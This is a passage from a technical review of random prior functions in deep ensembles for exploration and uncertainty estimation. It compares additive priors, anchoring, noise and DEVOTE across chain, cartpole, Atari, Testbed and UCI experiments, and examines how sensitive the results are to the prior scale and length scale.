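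All three methods learned much faster than a DQN that sometimes acts at random, but only the ensemble with additive priors scaled to large grids. Its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$, where $N$ is the grid's side length, so a grid with sides twice as long takes about eight times as many episodes. Theory predicts the same growth for a related algorithm that stores a separate value for every cell. Larger ensembles did better, but the benefit levelled off early.

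An agent counts as having learned if its average regret is below 0.9 per episode. An agent that never finds the reward has a regret of at least 0.99, so earning the reward in about one episode in eleven is enough. This lenient threshold affects the absolute learning times more than the comparison, since an agent that never finds the path would fail stricter thresholds too.

Dropout and NoisyNets, a method that learns how much noise to add to a network's weights, did not scale to large grids even after tuning. An agent that received a bonus for rarely visited states was much slower than the ensemble with priors, although it had access to exact visit counts.

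The test didn't include a seed ensemble. It would probably have done about as badly as the bootstrapped ensemble without a prior, because resampling adds little when the data are all zeros and tiny penalties.

The agent's input encoding also helps the priors. The input is a grid of zeros with a single 1 at the agent's position, so every cell has its own weights in the network's first layer. Training on visited cells never changes the first-layer weights of an unvisited cell, which makes it hard for the trainable part to accidentally cancel the prior there. In the regression test with three clusters, however, training cancelled the ReLU priors in the gaps as well. The chain therefore shows that priors can drive exploration when training does not cancel them at unvisited states, but its encoding makes that condition easy to meet.

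### Why pulling weights towards their start helped so little

On the chain, penalising distance from the starting weights had little or no benefit at any penalty strength that Osband and colleagues tried. Besides their two reasons for preferring a prior on outputs, they suggest that penalising the weights of a large network may be an ineffective way to control its outputs, and that training a network on top of a fixed random function may regularise the output function more effectively. They don't test this hypothesis separately.

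The design of the experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that the two priors differed in size. The additive prior had a scale of 10, so its random function was ten times as large as the output of an untrained network. The anchors were the starting weights, and tuning changed how strongly the penalty pulled towards them but not how far apart the anchors were.

That anchored prior is small because Glorot initialisation makes the starting weights smaller as the number of inputs grows, and the network has 3,600 inputs on the 60 × 60 grid. By a rough calculation, the values of an untrained network with one hidden layer of 20 units and zero biases have a standard deviation of about 0.02. Going right all the way incurs a total penalty of 0.01, so few members would have value estimates high enough to keep going once training had reduced the values further. With a prior scale of 10, the standard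 deviation is about 0.2.

The theory of very wide networks also predicts no gain from a prior at the scale of the initial weights. Pearce and colleagues recommend drawing the anchors from a separate, wider distribution. An ensemble anchored this way would test whether the difference came from the size of the prior or from where it acts. Anchoring at ordinary starting weights failed on the chain, but other anchors might work.

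### Cartpole and Montezuma's Revenge

A table of values could solve a small grid, so Osband and colleagues also tested a task that requires a network to generalise. In *cartpole swing-up*, the agent moves a cart to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The agent receives five numbers that describe the position and speed of the cart and the pole. In their version, it earns a reward only when the pole is within about 18 degrees of vertical, the cart is near the centre, and both are moving slowly. Moving the cart reduces the reward by 0.1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or ten simulated seconds.

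In the cart-pole swing-up task, an agent earns zero reward for doing nothing and, at first, negative reward for nearly every attempt to swing the pole. An agent without some source of optimism therefore learns not to move the cart. The bootstrapped ensemble with additive priors learned to swing the pole up. The bootstrapped ensemble without priors, an ordinary DQN, and D4PG (then a leading algorithm for continuous control) never earned any positive reward.

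This result is stronger evidence for additive priors than the chain experiment, because the inputs vary continuously and the trainable network could have cancelled the prior at states the agent had not reached. But Osband and colleagues left the anchored ensemble out of this test, so it doesn't show whether pulling weights towards their starting values works better here.

The third test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which hundreds of steps can pass between rewards even for a perfect player. The agent learned from pixels, and to save computation, all ensemble members shared the convolutional layers that process the image. Osband and colleagues ran several prior scales with three random seeds each and compared them with a DQN that included several standard improvements. The prior changed the agent's behaviour qualitatively, and they conclude that it can be critical to successful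 exploration. With three seeds per scale, the learning curves can show a large effect but only roughly estimate its size.

### Values that fit together across states

*Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron et al., 2018) explains why an agent needs more than the right amount of uncertainty at each state. It tests agents on a tree of length $L$, where the agent must choose "up" $L$ times in a row to earn a reward of 1. Choosing "down" ends the episode, and the action that means "up" varies randomly between states.

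Suppose an agent samples a value for every action in every state independently, and the distributions for the actions in a state are symmetric around the same number. The correct action in each state then has at most a 50% chance of getting the highest value, so the chance of $L$ correct choices is at most $2^{-L}$, however large the uncertainty is. For $L=20$, that is about one in a million. The sampled values have to be consistent along a path, just as a joint prediction has to be consistent across several labels.

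Each ensemble member is a single function trained on its own targets, so an optimistic value estimate at the end of a path spreads to the states leading there. Bootstrapped DQN, which Janz and colleagues describe as including prior networks, solved large trees. Two methods that add a Bayesian linear layer to a network did no better than acting at random, although such a layer had done well on bandits.

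Janz and colleagues propose Successor Uncertainties, a method that needs less computation. One network learns features of each state and action and predicts how much of each feature the agent will encounter. A Bayesian linear regression estimates how much reward each feature brings. The method calculates uncertainty about a path's value from uncertainty about the rewards of the features along it. On the trees, bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation to get close to this method's performance, because it trains an ensemble.

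On the chain, the new method's learning time grew as $N^{2.5}$, compared with $N^3$ for the additive-prior ensemble. At size 60, its fitted curve gives about 3,100 episodes. Janz and colleagues copied the ensemble's curve from the 2018 publication and didn't rerun the experiment, so the difference could partly reflect tuning. Their method also includes a prior, a normal distribution on the reward of each feature in the linear regression. This prior keeps the value of untried paths uncertain. The chain result therefore compares two ways of including a prior.

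Janz and colleagues also show that some earlier chain tasks were too easy. If the same action means "up" in every state, a single-neuron network that ignores the state can solve a tree of any length in a median of one episode, because it has a 50% chance of favoring the correct action. The 2018 chain avoids this by shuffling the actions across states.

Successor Uncertainties had a median human-normalised score of 2.09 on 49 Atari games, where 1 is human level, compared with 1.60 for bootstrapped DQN. It scored higher than bootstrapped DQN on 36 of the games, but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. The comparison used bootstrapped DQN without priors because results with priors were not available across the 49 games.

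### Noise instead of a fixed prior

In *Improving the Diversity of Bootstrapped DQN by Replacing Priors with Noise*, Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2022) argue that a fixed prior stops mattering late in training. The agent trains repeatedly on the same stored steps, so every ensemble member learns to cancel its prior at the states the agent often visits. Their ensemble members also share most layers, which makes the predictions more alike.

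They replace the prior with fresh random noise. At every update, each member's target becomes

$$r+\gamma Q(s',a^*)+\big(1+0.05\,\max_a Q(s,a)\big)\,\varepsilon_k ,$$

where $a^*$ is the action that the current network rates highest in $s'$ and $\varepsilon_k$ is a new normal draw. The factor in front makes the noise larger when the values are larger.

With random priors, ensemble members disagree less at familiar states. A Bayesian learner's uncertainty should also shrink there, so this objection to priors is weaker than it looks. It has some merit when every member has settled on the same mediocre strategy and has plenty of data about it. Noise on the targets can then move members off that strategy, whereas a prior acts mainly where data are scarce.

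But noise has the opposite weakness, since it can create disagreement only where there are data, as in the linear model with label noise. Noise that is redrawn each time a member trains on a step also largely averages out, unlike noise that stays fixed for each member. A member that trains on the same step 1,000 times gets 1,000 different noise values, so what remains is mostly jitter from the latest updates.

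Meng and colleagues compared their agent with and without noise on 49 Atari games, training each version once per game. By the best score reached during training, the agent with noise did better on 24 games, worse on 19 and the same on six. Leaving out ties, a result at least this favorable would occur about 27% of the time if noise made no difference. By the average score at the end of training, the agent with noise did better on 32 games, worse on 16 and the same on one. A result at least that favorable would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time, so noise probably helps late in training. Both versions scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

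Meng and colleagues cite an earlier report that additive priors didn't improve bootstrapped DQN, but they didn't test an agent with priors themselves. The "replacing priors" in their title refers to their argument, and they measured the gain over an agent with neither priors nor the proposed replacement. Most Atari games reward ordinary play often enough for an agent to learn, so an average over 49 games reflects many skills besides exploration.

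### Anchored ensembles that predict the next state

An agent can also learn a model that predicts the next state and then plan with it. Arcieri, Wölfle and Chatzi (2021) compared such models in *Which Model to Trust*, using the same planning algorithm for each. Their seed ensemble and anchored ensemble each had five networks. To choose an action, the agent simulated 500 random sequences of 20 actions and carried out the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. On a fraction of the steps, it instead sampled random actions and chose the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most.

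The table shows average returns on three of the six tasks. Rewards are mostly penalties for being away from the goal, so all the returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

| Task | One network | Seed ensemble | Anchored ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −425 | −353 | −408 |
| Inverted pendulum | −280 | −81 | −290 |
| Inverted double pendulum | −66 | −48 | −59 |

The seed ensemble beat the anchored ensemble by 4.7 standard errors of the difference on the inverted pendulum, by 3.7 on the double pendulum and by only 1.6 on the pendulum. It came second on most of the six tasks, usually behind a version of dropout that tunes its own rate. The anchored ensemble was generally no better than a single network, which surprised Arcieri and colleagues.

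Differences in network size can't explain these three results, because the two ensembles had the same width on two of the tasks and nearly the same on the third. The penalty is a more likely cause. It keeps each network close to its random starting point, which may make its predictions less accurate, and Arcieri and colleagues chose a planner whose success depends heavily on accuracy. Every model also trained on only the latest 2,000 steps, so there was relatively little data to offset the penalty.

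These tasks hardly need deep exploration. In the inverted pendulum, for example, the penalty is the square of the pole's angle, so at every step the agent gets feedback on how well it is doing. The experiment shows that anchoring can reduce performance when rewards are frequent. It doesn't contradict the cartpole result, where an agent received no reward until it had balanced the pole.

### How a fixed prior disturbs value learning

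The most recent study in this line, *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, starts from a problem in the bootstrapped DQN loss. The prior appears both in the target and in the estimate. Moving everything except the trainable network into one term gives an altered reward, which for a prior $g$, with its scale included, is

$$\tilde r = r+\gamma g(s',a')-g(s,a).$$

Suppose the environment gives zero reward, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and one ensemble member's prior is 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6 at three consecutive states. The trainable network then learns from altered rewards of −1.295 and +1.094. These mostly cancel along the path, with a discounted sum of −0.21, so a perfect learner would still reach the right answer, the true value minus the prior. A real network has to learn that answer from its own imperfect targets while the altered rewards fluctuate. The fluctuations are larger if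 the prior varies quickly from one state to the next, and the same property keeps disagreement high in gaps in regression data.

The proposed agent, DEVOTE, splits the trainable part into three networks with separate losses.

- A base network learns the average value from the real rewards only.
- A corrector learns to output $-g$ at the visited states, as in prior fitting. The remainder, $g$ plus the corrector, is close to zero at familiar states and larger elsewhere.
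- A third network learns how much of this remainder lies ahead, so a state near an unexplored region also gets a high score.

Under ideal conditions, a set of networks that minimises the three losses also minimises the original one. Separating the losses prevents an error in one part from being hidden by an opposite error in another, and the team identifies this cancellation as how the prior reaches the reward estimate. The full agent also passes on the absolute value of the remainder instead of its signed value. DEVOTE acts on the average over members rather than following one member per episode, so if two members have remainders of +0.6 and −0.6, the signed average is zero while the average absolute value is 0.6.

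The team tested the signed version on cartpole swing-up without exploration. They froze a partly trained policy, trained only the value networks for two million steps, and labelled test states as familiar or unfamiliar by how often the policy visited similar ones. Both the original and the separated losses used additive priors made from random cosine waves. The separated version had a higher OOD AUROC, and its uncertainty tracked the error in the estimated values better, across the prior shapes they tried. The original version was almost equally uncertain at familiar and unfamiliar states.

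On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the same change improved both measures only when the priors varied slowly enough. On cartpole, both versions also predicted values badly in some rarely visited regions, so the change helped the agent recognize unfamiliar states but not estimate their values accurately. Every agent in this test had a prior, so the test shows how to use a prior better but doesn't measure what an ensemble gains from having one.

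Separating the losses also means that DEVOTE's uncertainty about a state doesn't depend on the rewards found there. Osband and colleagues would probably object to this, because it makes the bonus resemble the visit counts they criticised in 2018. They argue that in a linear bandit with $d$ dimensions, visiting every region to within a distance $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^d$ measurements, while learning the reward takes on the order of $d$. With ten dimensions and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is about ten billion measurements against about ten. Such a bonus suits tasks in which the agent has no idea where the reward is, but it is wasteful when the rewards already seen rule out most of the places left to visit.

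### Coverage and return in 2026

The team first removed all rewards and measured *coverage*, the share of possible states that an agent visits. The tasks were a 50 × 50 version of DeepSea (a grid much like the 2018 chain), a spiral maze, and Cheetah, where coverage refers to the robot's velocities. One baseline was an ensemble of the 2018 type, with random ReLU networks as priors. Another was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that explores by adding randomness to its actions. The other two were prior fitting used as a reward for novelty and SOMBRL, which seeks out states where a learned model of the environment is uncertain.

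Averaged over five seeds, DEVOTE had the best coverage in the maze and on Cheetah and equalled the best baseline on DeepSea. The 2018-type ensemble did well in the maze but gave little benefit on the other two. Its weak result on DeepSea is surprising given its success on the chain. One possible reason is the budget of 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes of 50 steps, compared with up to 500,000 episodes in 2018. The underlying learning algorithm also differed.

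DEVOTE had a tuning advantage because the team chose the length scale of its prior separately for each task in a preliminary exploration test. None of the baselines was a value ensemble without priors, so the results can't show how much the 2018-style prior improved on plain ensemble disagreement in the maze.

Removing parts of DEVOTE one at a time showed that the choice of prior doesn't limit performance in every environment. On DeepSea, replacing the cosine-wave prior made little difference, because the agent's position is again encoded as a single 1 among zeros, and almost any random function can then distinguish new cells from visited ones. In the spiral maze, the most important part was a periodic *soft reset*, which moves the weights of the exploration policy and the lookahead network partway back to random values.

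A simpler, U-shaped maze shows why. After exploring one corridor, the agent has to turn around and head for the other. With resets, it expanded into the second corridor between 250,000 and 500,000 steps. Without them, it stayed in the first, even though the second was still unvisited. As training continued, a growing share of the policy's units became almost inactive, which makes it harder for a network to learn a new goal. An agent can therefore explore little even with a good prior, because its policy has stopped following the disagreement.

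For this reason, coverage and reward are both indirect measures of disagreement. The team's last two tasks show how much the two can differ. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving towards a goal behind a wall and a large bonus for reaching it. In PickAndPlace, a robot arm earns reward for lifting a cube, wherever it moves the cube, and a bonus only if the cube reaches a target off to the side. In both tasks, the agent learns a useful skill but then gets stuck unless it explores.

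DEVOTE earned the highest return on both AntMaze and PickAndPlace after 40 million steps and reached the bonus earlier than the baselines. Prior fitting was the only baseline that solved AntMaze, and it covered the whole maze. In PickAndPlace, prior fitting moved the cube to fewer places than SAC, which has no measure of novelty.

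## How much the results depend on the prior scale

A random prior keeps the predictions of an ensemble's members apart only if its size and shape are suitable, and the experimenter has to choose both. In most of the experiments where priors helped, the experimenter had first searched for a good size or shape. A reader therefore needs to know how much of the gain would remain with a worse choice, and whether the ensemble without priors was tuned comparably.

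The sweeps suggest that additive priors work across a fairly wide range of scales, at least for joint predictions. In some tasks, the shape of the random function matters more than its scale. Plain ensembles were rarely tuned as extensively.

### The sweeps side by side

The table lists the sweeps. A dash means that the experimenters compared several values without choosing one. For priors made of random cosine waves, the setting is the length scale $\ell$, the distance over which the random function changes. The Neural Testbed uses β for the temperature of its data generator, but β means something else in this report, so the temperature is $\rho$ here.

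| Study and test | Values tried | Value chosen | Chosen on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues (2018), chain, additive prior | Grid of scales | 10 | Learning on the chain | Solved much larger grids than with no prior |
| Same study, chain, pull towards starting weights | Grid of penalty strengths | 0.1 | Learning on the chain | Little or no benefit at any strength |
| Same study, cartpole | Several scales | – | – | Small scales got stuck, large ones learned late |
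| Same study, Montezuma's Revenge | Several scales | – | – | Behaviour changed qualitatively |
| Osband and colleagues (2021), Neural Testbed | Scales in a larger search | Depends on $\rho$ | Marginal score plus a tenth of the joint score | Joint score 25% lower than for seeds |
| *Epistemic Neural Networks*, epinet | Much smaller to much larger | – | – | Joint predictions got worse in both directions |
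| Dwaracherla and colleagues, Neural Testbed | 0.3, 1 and 3, each divided by $\rho$ or $\sqrt\rho$ | Best per problem, or one for all | Testbed score | Not very sensitive near the right size |
| Same study, CIFAR-10, ten members | 1, 3, 10, 30 | Best per training size | Score on that problem | Better joint predictions than seeds |
| Same study, CIFAR-10, corrupted labels | 0, 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | Best of the five | Score on that problem | No gain over seeds |
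| D'Angelo and Henning, small two-dimensional data | Two distributions of weights | – | – | Similar fit, very different uncertainty away from the data |
| *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, UCI, cosine priors | $\ell$ = 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 0.25 | AUROC on the missing third | 0.844, against 0.802 for $\ell=0.5$ |
| Same study, UCI, ReLU priors | 50 to 400 units, one or two layers | 100 units, two layers | Comparison of architectures | 0.749 |
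| Same study, values of a fixed policy | $\ell$ = 0.5, 1, 2.5, 5, 10 | – | – | Separate losses helped on Cheetah only from 2.5 upwards |
| Same study, exploration | $\ell$ = 1, 2.5, 5, 7.5 | 1 or 7.5, per environment | Preliminary exploration runs | Large in the maze and on Cheetah, none on DeepSea |

He and colleagues also tuned the size of the function they added to their image classifiers.

The scales in the table aren't comparable between studies, because β multiplies the prior network's output, and the size of that output varies between networks. By rough calculation, a prior with β = 10 has a standard deviation of about 0.2 on the chain's 60 × 60 grid but about 1.2 on a 10 × 10 grid, where the network has fewer inputs, although the largest possible reward is 0.99 on both.

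### Too small and too large

In cartpole swing-up, where the agent must swing a pole upright before it earns anything, Osband and colleagues found that setting β too low had different effects from setting it too high. With a small β, the agent settled early on standing still and earned nothing. With a large β, the prior's influence took longer to fade, but they expected the agent to learn a good policy eventually. They write that the chain showed the same pattern.

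In the linear model with two weights, a larger prior scale means that more data is needed to reduce disagreement. With a fixed penalty of weight 1 and label noise of variance 0.1, the disagreement at the seen input after $n$ observations is $\beta/(10n+1)$. Bringing it down to 0.01 takes about 10 observations for β = 1, 100 for β = 10 and 1,000 for β = 100. A long enough run can therefore make up for a prior that is too large. A longer run may not help if the prior is too small, because no ensemble member explores the places where the needed data would be collected.

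For exploration, a β that is too large therefore seems safer than one that is too small, provided the run is long enough. Over a short run, a large β could lead to high regret, as the widest posterior did in the bandit experiments of Riquelme and colleagues.

Reward is also hard to use for choosing β on the tasks that need a prior. When a task has one rare reward, a sweep over β is uninformative until some agent finds it. For example, if an experimenter tries three scales on cartpole and all are too small, every run ends with zero reward, and the sweep doesn't show whether to raise or lower β.

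### Tuning for each problem and for all problems at once

Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned their ensembles on the Testbed's 100-dimensional problems in two ways. In per-problem tuning, they picked the best settings for each problem after averaging over ten random seeds. In global tuning, they used one set of settings for every problem.

The ranking by joint predictions depended on the tuning procedure. With per-problem tuning, adding bootstrapping to an ensemble with priors made almost no difference, but with global tuning, the ensemble with both priors and bootstrapping beat all the others. Dwaracherla and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping makes an ensemble more robust to its settings. Their claim that priors significantly improve joint predictions on the Testbed refers to per-problem tuning.

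A linear calculation in their appendix suggests why bootstrapping has this effect. Suppose that $T$ training inputs cover all directions evenly, the true weights have standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$. An ensemble with prior draws and no bootstrapping then matches the posterior only if its prior scale is

$$\beta=\sigma_0\sqrt{1+T\sigma_0^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The right scale grows with the amount of data, because the prior has to make up for the missing label noise. With $\sigma_0=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, it is about 32 for 100 training points and about 1,000 for 100,000. The Testbed's 100-dimensional problems cover that whole range of sizes, so no single scale can suit them all. With correct label noise, the right scale is 1 whatever the size of the training set, so one setting can serve every problem. The Testbed's networks aren't linear, so these exact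 values won't apply to them, but the right scale probably still grows with the amount of data when the label noise is missing.

The appendix also covers the case of almost noiseless labels, in which an ensemble with priors but no bootstrapping can be close to optimal. The labels of clean photographs fit that description. Bootstrapping added nothing on CIFAR-10 when Dwaracherla and colleagues picked the best of four scales for each training size. In another CIFAR-10 test, they fixed the scale at 3 for every size and ensemble, and bootstrapping clearly improved joint predictions. They acknowledge that 3 might not have been the best scale. That test also randomised 1% of the labels, so the different result can't be attributed to the choice of scale alone.

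An ensemble with prior functions doesn't always need its prior scale tuned for each problem to outperform a plain deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the 100-member ensembles used a prior scale of 30 for all four training sizes, from 10 images to 50,000. Their joint predictions were much better than the plain ensemble's.

Tuning the prior scale for each problem can be fair. A hospital that trains an ensemble on its own photographs of skin lesions can tune the scale for that one problem, as long as it uses labelled photographs that are not in the final test. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe no separate validation set for CIFAR-10. If they tuned on the test set, their results probably overstate the benefit of the priors only slightly, because they had at most five candidate scales and the test set is large.

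### The length scale

DEVOTE, a 2026 exploration agent, needs little tuning of its prior scale. A squashing function keeps each prior between −1 and 1. The agent also divides the value it learns from rewards by a running estimate of that value's 5th-to-95th-percentile range, unless the range is below 1. The team could therefore keep the weight of the uncertainty bonus at 1 in every environment, but they had to choose a length scale, which they set separately for each one.

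| Environment | What describes a state | Chosen $\ell$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea | One cell of a 50 × 50 grid | 1 |
| Spiral maze | 2 numbers | 1 |
| Cheetah | 17 numbers | 7.5 |
| AntMaze | 31 numbers | 7.5 |
| PickAndPlace | 27 numbers | 1 |

On DeepSea, the four length scales gave nearly the same coverage. In the maze and on Cheetah, the choice of scale made a large difference, and the best scales for the two tasks were at opposite ends of the range.

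*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* attributes this to how hard the prior is to cancel at visited states. Suppose two state-action pairs differ by 0.5 in each dimension. The maze has 4 state and action dimensions, and a prior with $\ell=1$ has a correlation of 0.61 between the two pairs, so cancelling the prior at one also removes a good part of it at the other. Cheetah has 23 dimensions, and the correlation with the same prior is only 0.06. The agent would then have to cancel the prior almost separately at every pair, and familiar states would keep looking new. With $\ell=7.5$, the correlation on Cheetah is 0.95.

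PickAndPlace doesn't fit this explanation. The robot arm's state has 27 numbers, more than Cheetah's, yet $\ell=1$ did best in the sweep. This may be because several of those numbers, such as the goal's position, never change, so states vary in fewer than 27 dimensions.

All five chosen values also lie at an end of the range, 1 or 7.5. This matters little on DeepSea, but in the maze and on Cheetah an even shorter or longer length scale might have done better, so the sweep doesn't show where performance would start to fall again.

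The range of suitable length scales also depends on the training method. When the team trained only the value networks for a fixed policy on Cheetah, networks trained with the original 2018 loss greatly overestimated the value of the starting state, especially with short length scales. An ensemble trained with that loss may need a smoother prior than one trained with the separate losses.

### How the length scale for the UCI data was chosen

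The comparison on eight UCI data sets, which removed the middle third of the points along one input, used $\ell=0.25$ for its headline result. The team tried 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 and gives no rule for choosing among them. It reports that 0.25 had the best mean AUROC, which is also the headline result, so the choice relied on the out-of-distribution points that were supposed to test it.

That alone doesn't show that the result is inflated. A length scale chosen on some data sets can be tested on another, and the published scores allow a partial check. A length scale of 0.25 scored better than 0.5 on six of the eight data sets, tied on Naval and scored worse by 0.009 on Energy. Whichever data set is left out, the other seven still favor 0.25 over 0.5, so the preference is stable, at least against its closest rival.

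The size of the gain depends on the length scale $\ell$, but the ranking seems robust to it. The mean AUROC was 0.734 for the bootstrapped ensemble, 0.844 for the cosine priors with $\ell=0.25$ and 0.802 with $\ell=0.5$, so doubling the length scale removes 38% of the gain. With either value, the cosine priors beat the bootstrapped ensemble on seven of the eight data sets.

Short length scales scored best because they leave more of the prior's variation in the gap where points are missing. The team rescaled each input to run from 0 to 1. If the missing third of the points spans a third of that range, its middle is about 0.17 from the nearest data along that input. For a prior cancelled at a single point, the standard deviation remaining at that distance is 0.60 for $\ell=0.25$, 0.17 for $\ell=1$ and 0.04 for $\ell=4$. The shortest length scale tested scored best here too, so an even shorter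 one could have scored higher.

The average correlation between disagreement and error would have favoured $\ell=0.5$ over 0.25, but only slightly (0.191 against 0.176). Both correlations were well below the bootstrapped ensemble's 0.304. On the synthetic task, where the true function had a length scale of 1, the two settings had the same AUROC, but the correlation was higher for $\ell=0.5$, which is closer to the true value.

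### Anchor variance and what accuracy can detect

The prior scale of an anchored ensemble is the standard deviation of its anchors, not a factor β multiplying a random function. This standard deviation also sets how strongly the penalty pulls each weight toward its anchor. On the chain task, Osband and colleagues left it at the scale of the initial weights.

In the two-weight model, both the average prediction and the disagreement depend on the anchor scale β. The example here has one label, $y=2$ at the input (1, 0), with noise of variance 0.1. It uses the penalty of Pearce and colleagues, which weakens as β grows. The average prediction at the seen input is $10\beta^2y/(10\beta^2+1)$. The disagreement is $\beta/(10\beta^2+1)$ at the seen input and β at the unseen one.

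| Anchor scale β | Average prediction at the seen input | Disagreement at the seen input | Disagreement at the unseen input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 10 |

Validation data from the seen input would rule out β = 0.1, because the penalty then pulls the prediction far from the label. They could hardly distinguish β = 1 from β = 10, since those predictions differ by 0.18 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Accuracy can therefore help detect an anchor scale that is too small, but it is almost no help in detecting one that is too large. For an additive prior with a fixed penalty, accuracy at the seen input doesn't help detect a scale that is too small either.

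The same problem occurs in a real network. D'Angelo and Henning compared two weight distributions, and the fit alone would have given a user no reason to prefer one to the other.

The prior in an anchored ensemble also depends on how large the bias anchors are relative to the weight anchors, so reporting a single anchor variance doesn't fully describe it. In the sine-curve test of Pearce and colleagues, the anchors for the hidden weights and for the biases both had variance 10, and about 37% of the hidden units switched on or off outside the data. If the biases had one fifth of the weights' standard deviation, only about 8% would. Far fewer units could then add to the ensemble's disagreement outside the data, even though the anchor scale for the weights would be the same.

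### The search that the baseline did not get

A plain deep ensemble has settings that act like a prior scale. The size of the initial weights determines how much the members differ before training, while weight decay and training length determine how much of that difference remains. A fair comparison would tune these settings as thoroughly as the prior scale β.

On the chain, Osband and colleagues tuned the competing methods by grid search, varying the rate of random actions for the ordinary DQN, the dropout rate, how often NoisyNets redraw their noise, and the size of the bonus for rarely visited states. They list no tuned setting for the bootstrapped ensemble without a prior, the baseline that isolates the prior's effect. That ensemble started from ordinary Glorot weights. The ensemble with the additive prior started from the same weights and added a tuned random function ten times as large.

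On the Testbed, Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned the seed ensemble over five strengths of weight decay. They tuned the ensemble with priors over the same five strengths combined with six candidate prior scales, for up to 30 settings. Even if every setting were equally good and scores differed only by chance, the best of 30 would be expected to beat the best of 5 by about 0.9 standard deviations of that chance variation. The gap in joint predictions was probably too large for this to explain, since the seed ensemble did little better than an agent that always predicts 50% when training data were scarce.

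The five strengths of weight decay also didn't include zero, which matters because a penalty towards zero removes the variety that comes from different seeds. The earlier search by Osband and colleagues tests that concern better. It covered seven strengths, the strongest a million times the weakest, with two scaling formulas and five ensemble sizes, up to 70 combinations in all. The best of these still had almost the same joint score as a single network, so a weaker penalty alone doesn't seem to fix a seed ensemble on the Testbed.

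The UCI comparison was less even. The team tried five length scales for the cosine priors and eight architectures for the ReLU priors, but it describes one configuration for the baseline, a bootstrapped ensemble with two layers of 100 units, a weight decay of 0.0001 and 500 passes through the data. The eight architectures didn't help the ReLU priors much, as their mean AUROC was only 0.015 above the baseline's. An equal search might have raised the baseline's AUROC by a similar amount, which would erase the lead of the ReLU priors but not that of the cosine priors.

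None of these searches varied the size of the starting weights, which is a seed ensemble's closest equivalent to β. In the theory of very wide networks, an additive prior with the same architecture and β = 10 multiplies the initial spread by $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10. Multiplying the last layer's starting weights by 10 would give a seed ensemble about the same initial spread.

However, the two changes would affect training differently. Larger weights in the last layer increase the gradients that reach the earlier layers, so the network learns differently and may need a different learning rate. An additive prior changes the spread without changing the trainable network's starting weights. Osband and colleagues argued for it in 2018 on these grounds, suggesting that it separates the two roles of the starting weights, which are to set the spread and to begin training. If they are right, part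 of the baseline's disadvantage is real, because changing its spread also disturbs its training. If a seed ensemble with larger starting weights trained just as well, much of the advantage of a ReLU prior could disappear.

That experiment would take little compute on the Testbed or on the eleven-point regression problem. It would tune both ensembles over the same number of settings, using the same score on familiar data. For the seed ensemble, the settings would vary the size of the last-layer weights, the weight decay (including zero), and the number of training passes.

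### Choosing the scale by joint log-loss

Defenders of random priors can argue that choosing the prior scale β doesn't require out-of-distribution data. Joint log-loss is computed on labelled in-distribution examples and is sensitive to disagreement between ensemble members, so it can reveal a bad β that marginal scores miss.

The Testbed supports this up to a point. Osband and colleagues chose each method's settings by the marginal score plus a tenth of the joint score. That sum is 0.264 for the seed ensemble and 0.231 for the ensemble with priors. The marginal part is 0.001 worse with priors, so the whole improvement comes from the joint part. Tuning on marginal scores alone would not have favored using the prior. With the tuned settings, the methods also ranked nearly the same by joint score when the data came from networks with other activation functions or widths, so the results can't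 have depended on an exact match between the settings and one data-generating network.

Joint log-loss measures disagreement at familiar inputs, and the scale that scores best there can be wrong elsewhere. Without bootstrapping, the linear formula above gives a scale of about 10 after ten training points and about 100 after 1,000, when the true prior has a scale of 1. Since the disagreement at an unseen input equals the prior scale β, an experimenter who followed the formula would overstate the uncertainty there tenfold or a hundredfold. Dwaracherla and colleagues derive the formula for a distance between the ensemble's weights and the true posterior. They argue that the joint score approaches this distance as it covers more labels.

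In practice, joint log-loss is computed over about ten labels, and with a large training set it barely depends on β. In the two-weight model with the fixed penalty, the members' disagreement at the seen input after 1,000 observations is 0.0001 for β = 1 and 0.003 for β = 30. Both are negligible next to the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.32, and the expected log-loss of ten labels differs by less than 0.0001 between the two values of β. At the unseen input, however, the disagreements are 1 and 30.

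An experimenter could get round this by tuning the prior scale on a small subset, where the prior still affects the score, and then training on all the data. Without bootstrapping, the scale chosen this way would depend on the size of the subset. With label noise of the right size, the linear model has the same best scale at every training size, so a scale tuned on the subset would also suit the full dataset. Bootstrapping is therefore more useful than its small effect in the tuned comparisons suggests.

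On CIFAR-10, the repeated labels in dyadic sampling may also push the chosen scale up, because they reward confident disagreement too much.

Choosing the length scale on a validation set that imitates the gap would be more direct. The UCI design removes the middle third along one input variable at a time, so an experimenter could choose the scale on gaps along half of the variables and report the AUROC on gaps along the other half. This would still assume that the real gap resembles the artificial ones.

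### Choosing the scale from knowledge of the problem

The other reply is that a prior should express what the experimenter knows about the problem before seeing the data. Lu and Van Roy suggested choosing the prior so that the models' predictions cover the plausible outcomes.

The Testbed is the ideal case for this advice, because its priors share the generator's architecture. The labels depend on the generator's output divided by the temperature $\rho$, so a prior scale of $1/\rho$ reproduces the distribution of the true function. This scale is 100 at the lowest temperature, 10 at the middle one and 2 at the highest, and it is one of the six candidates that Dwaracherla and colleagues tried. Someone who knew the architecture but not the temperature, and used a scale of 10 at every temperature, would have a prior ten times too small for the cleanest labels and five times too large for the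 noisiest.

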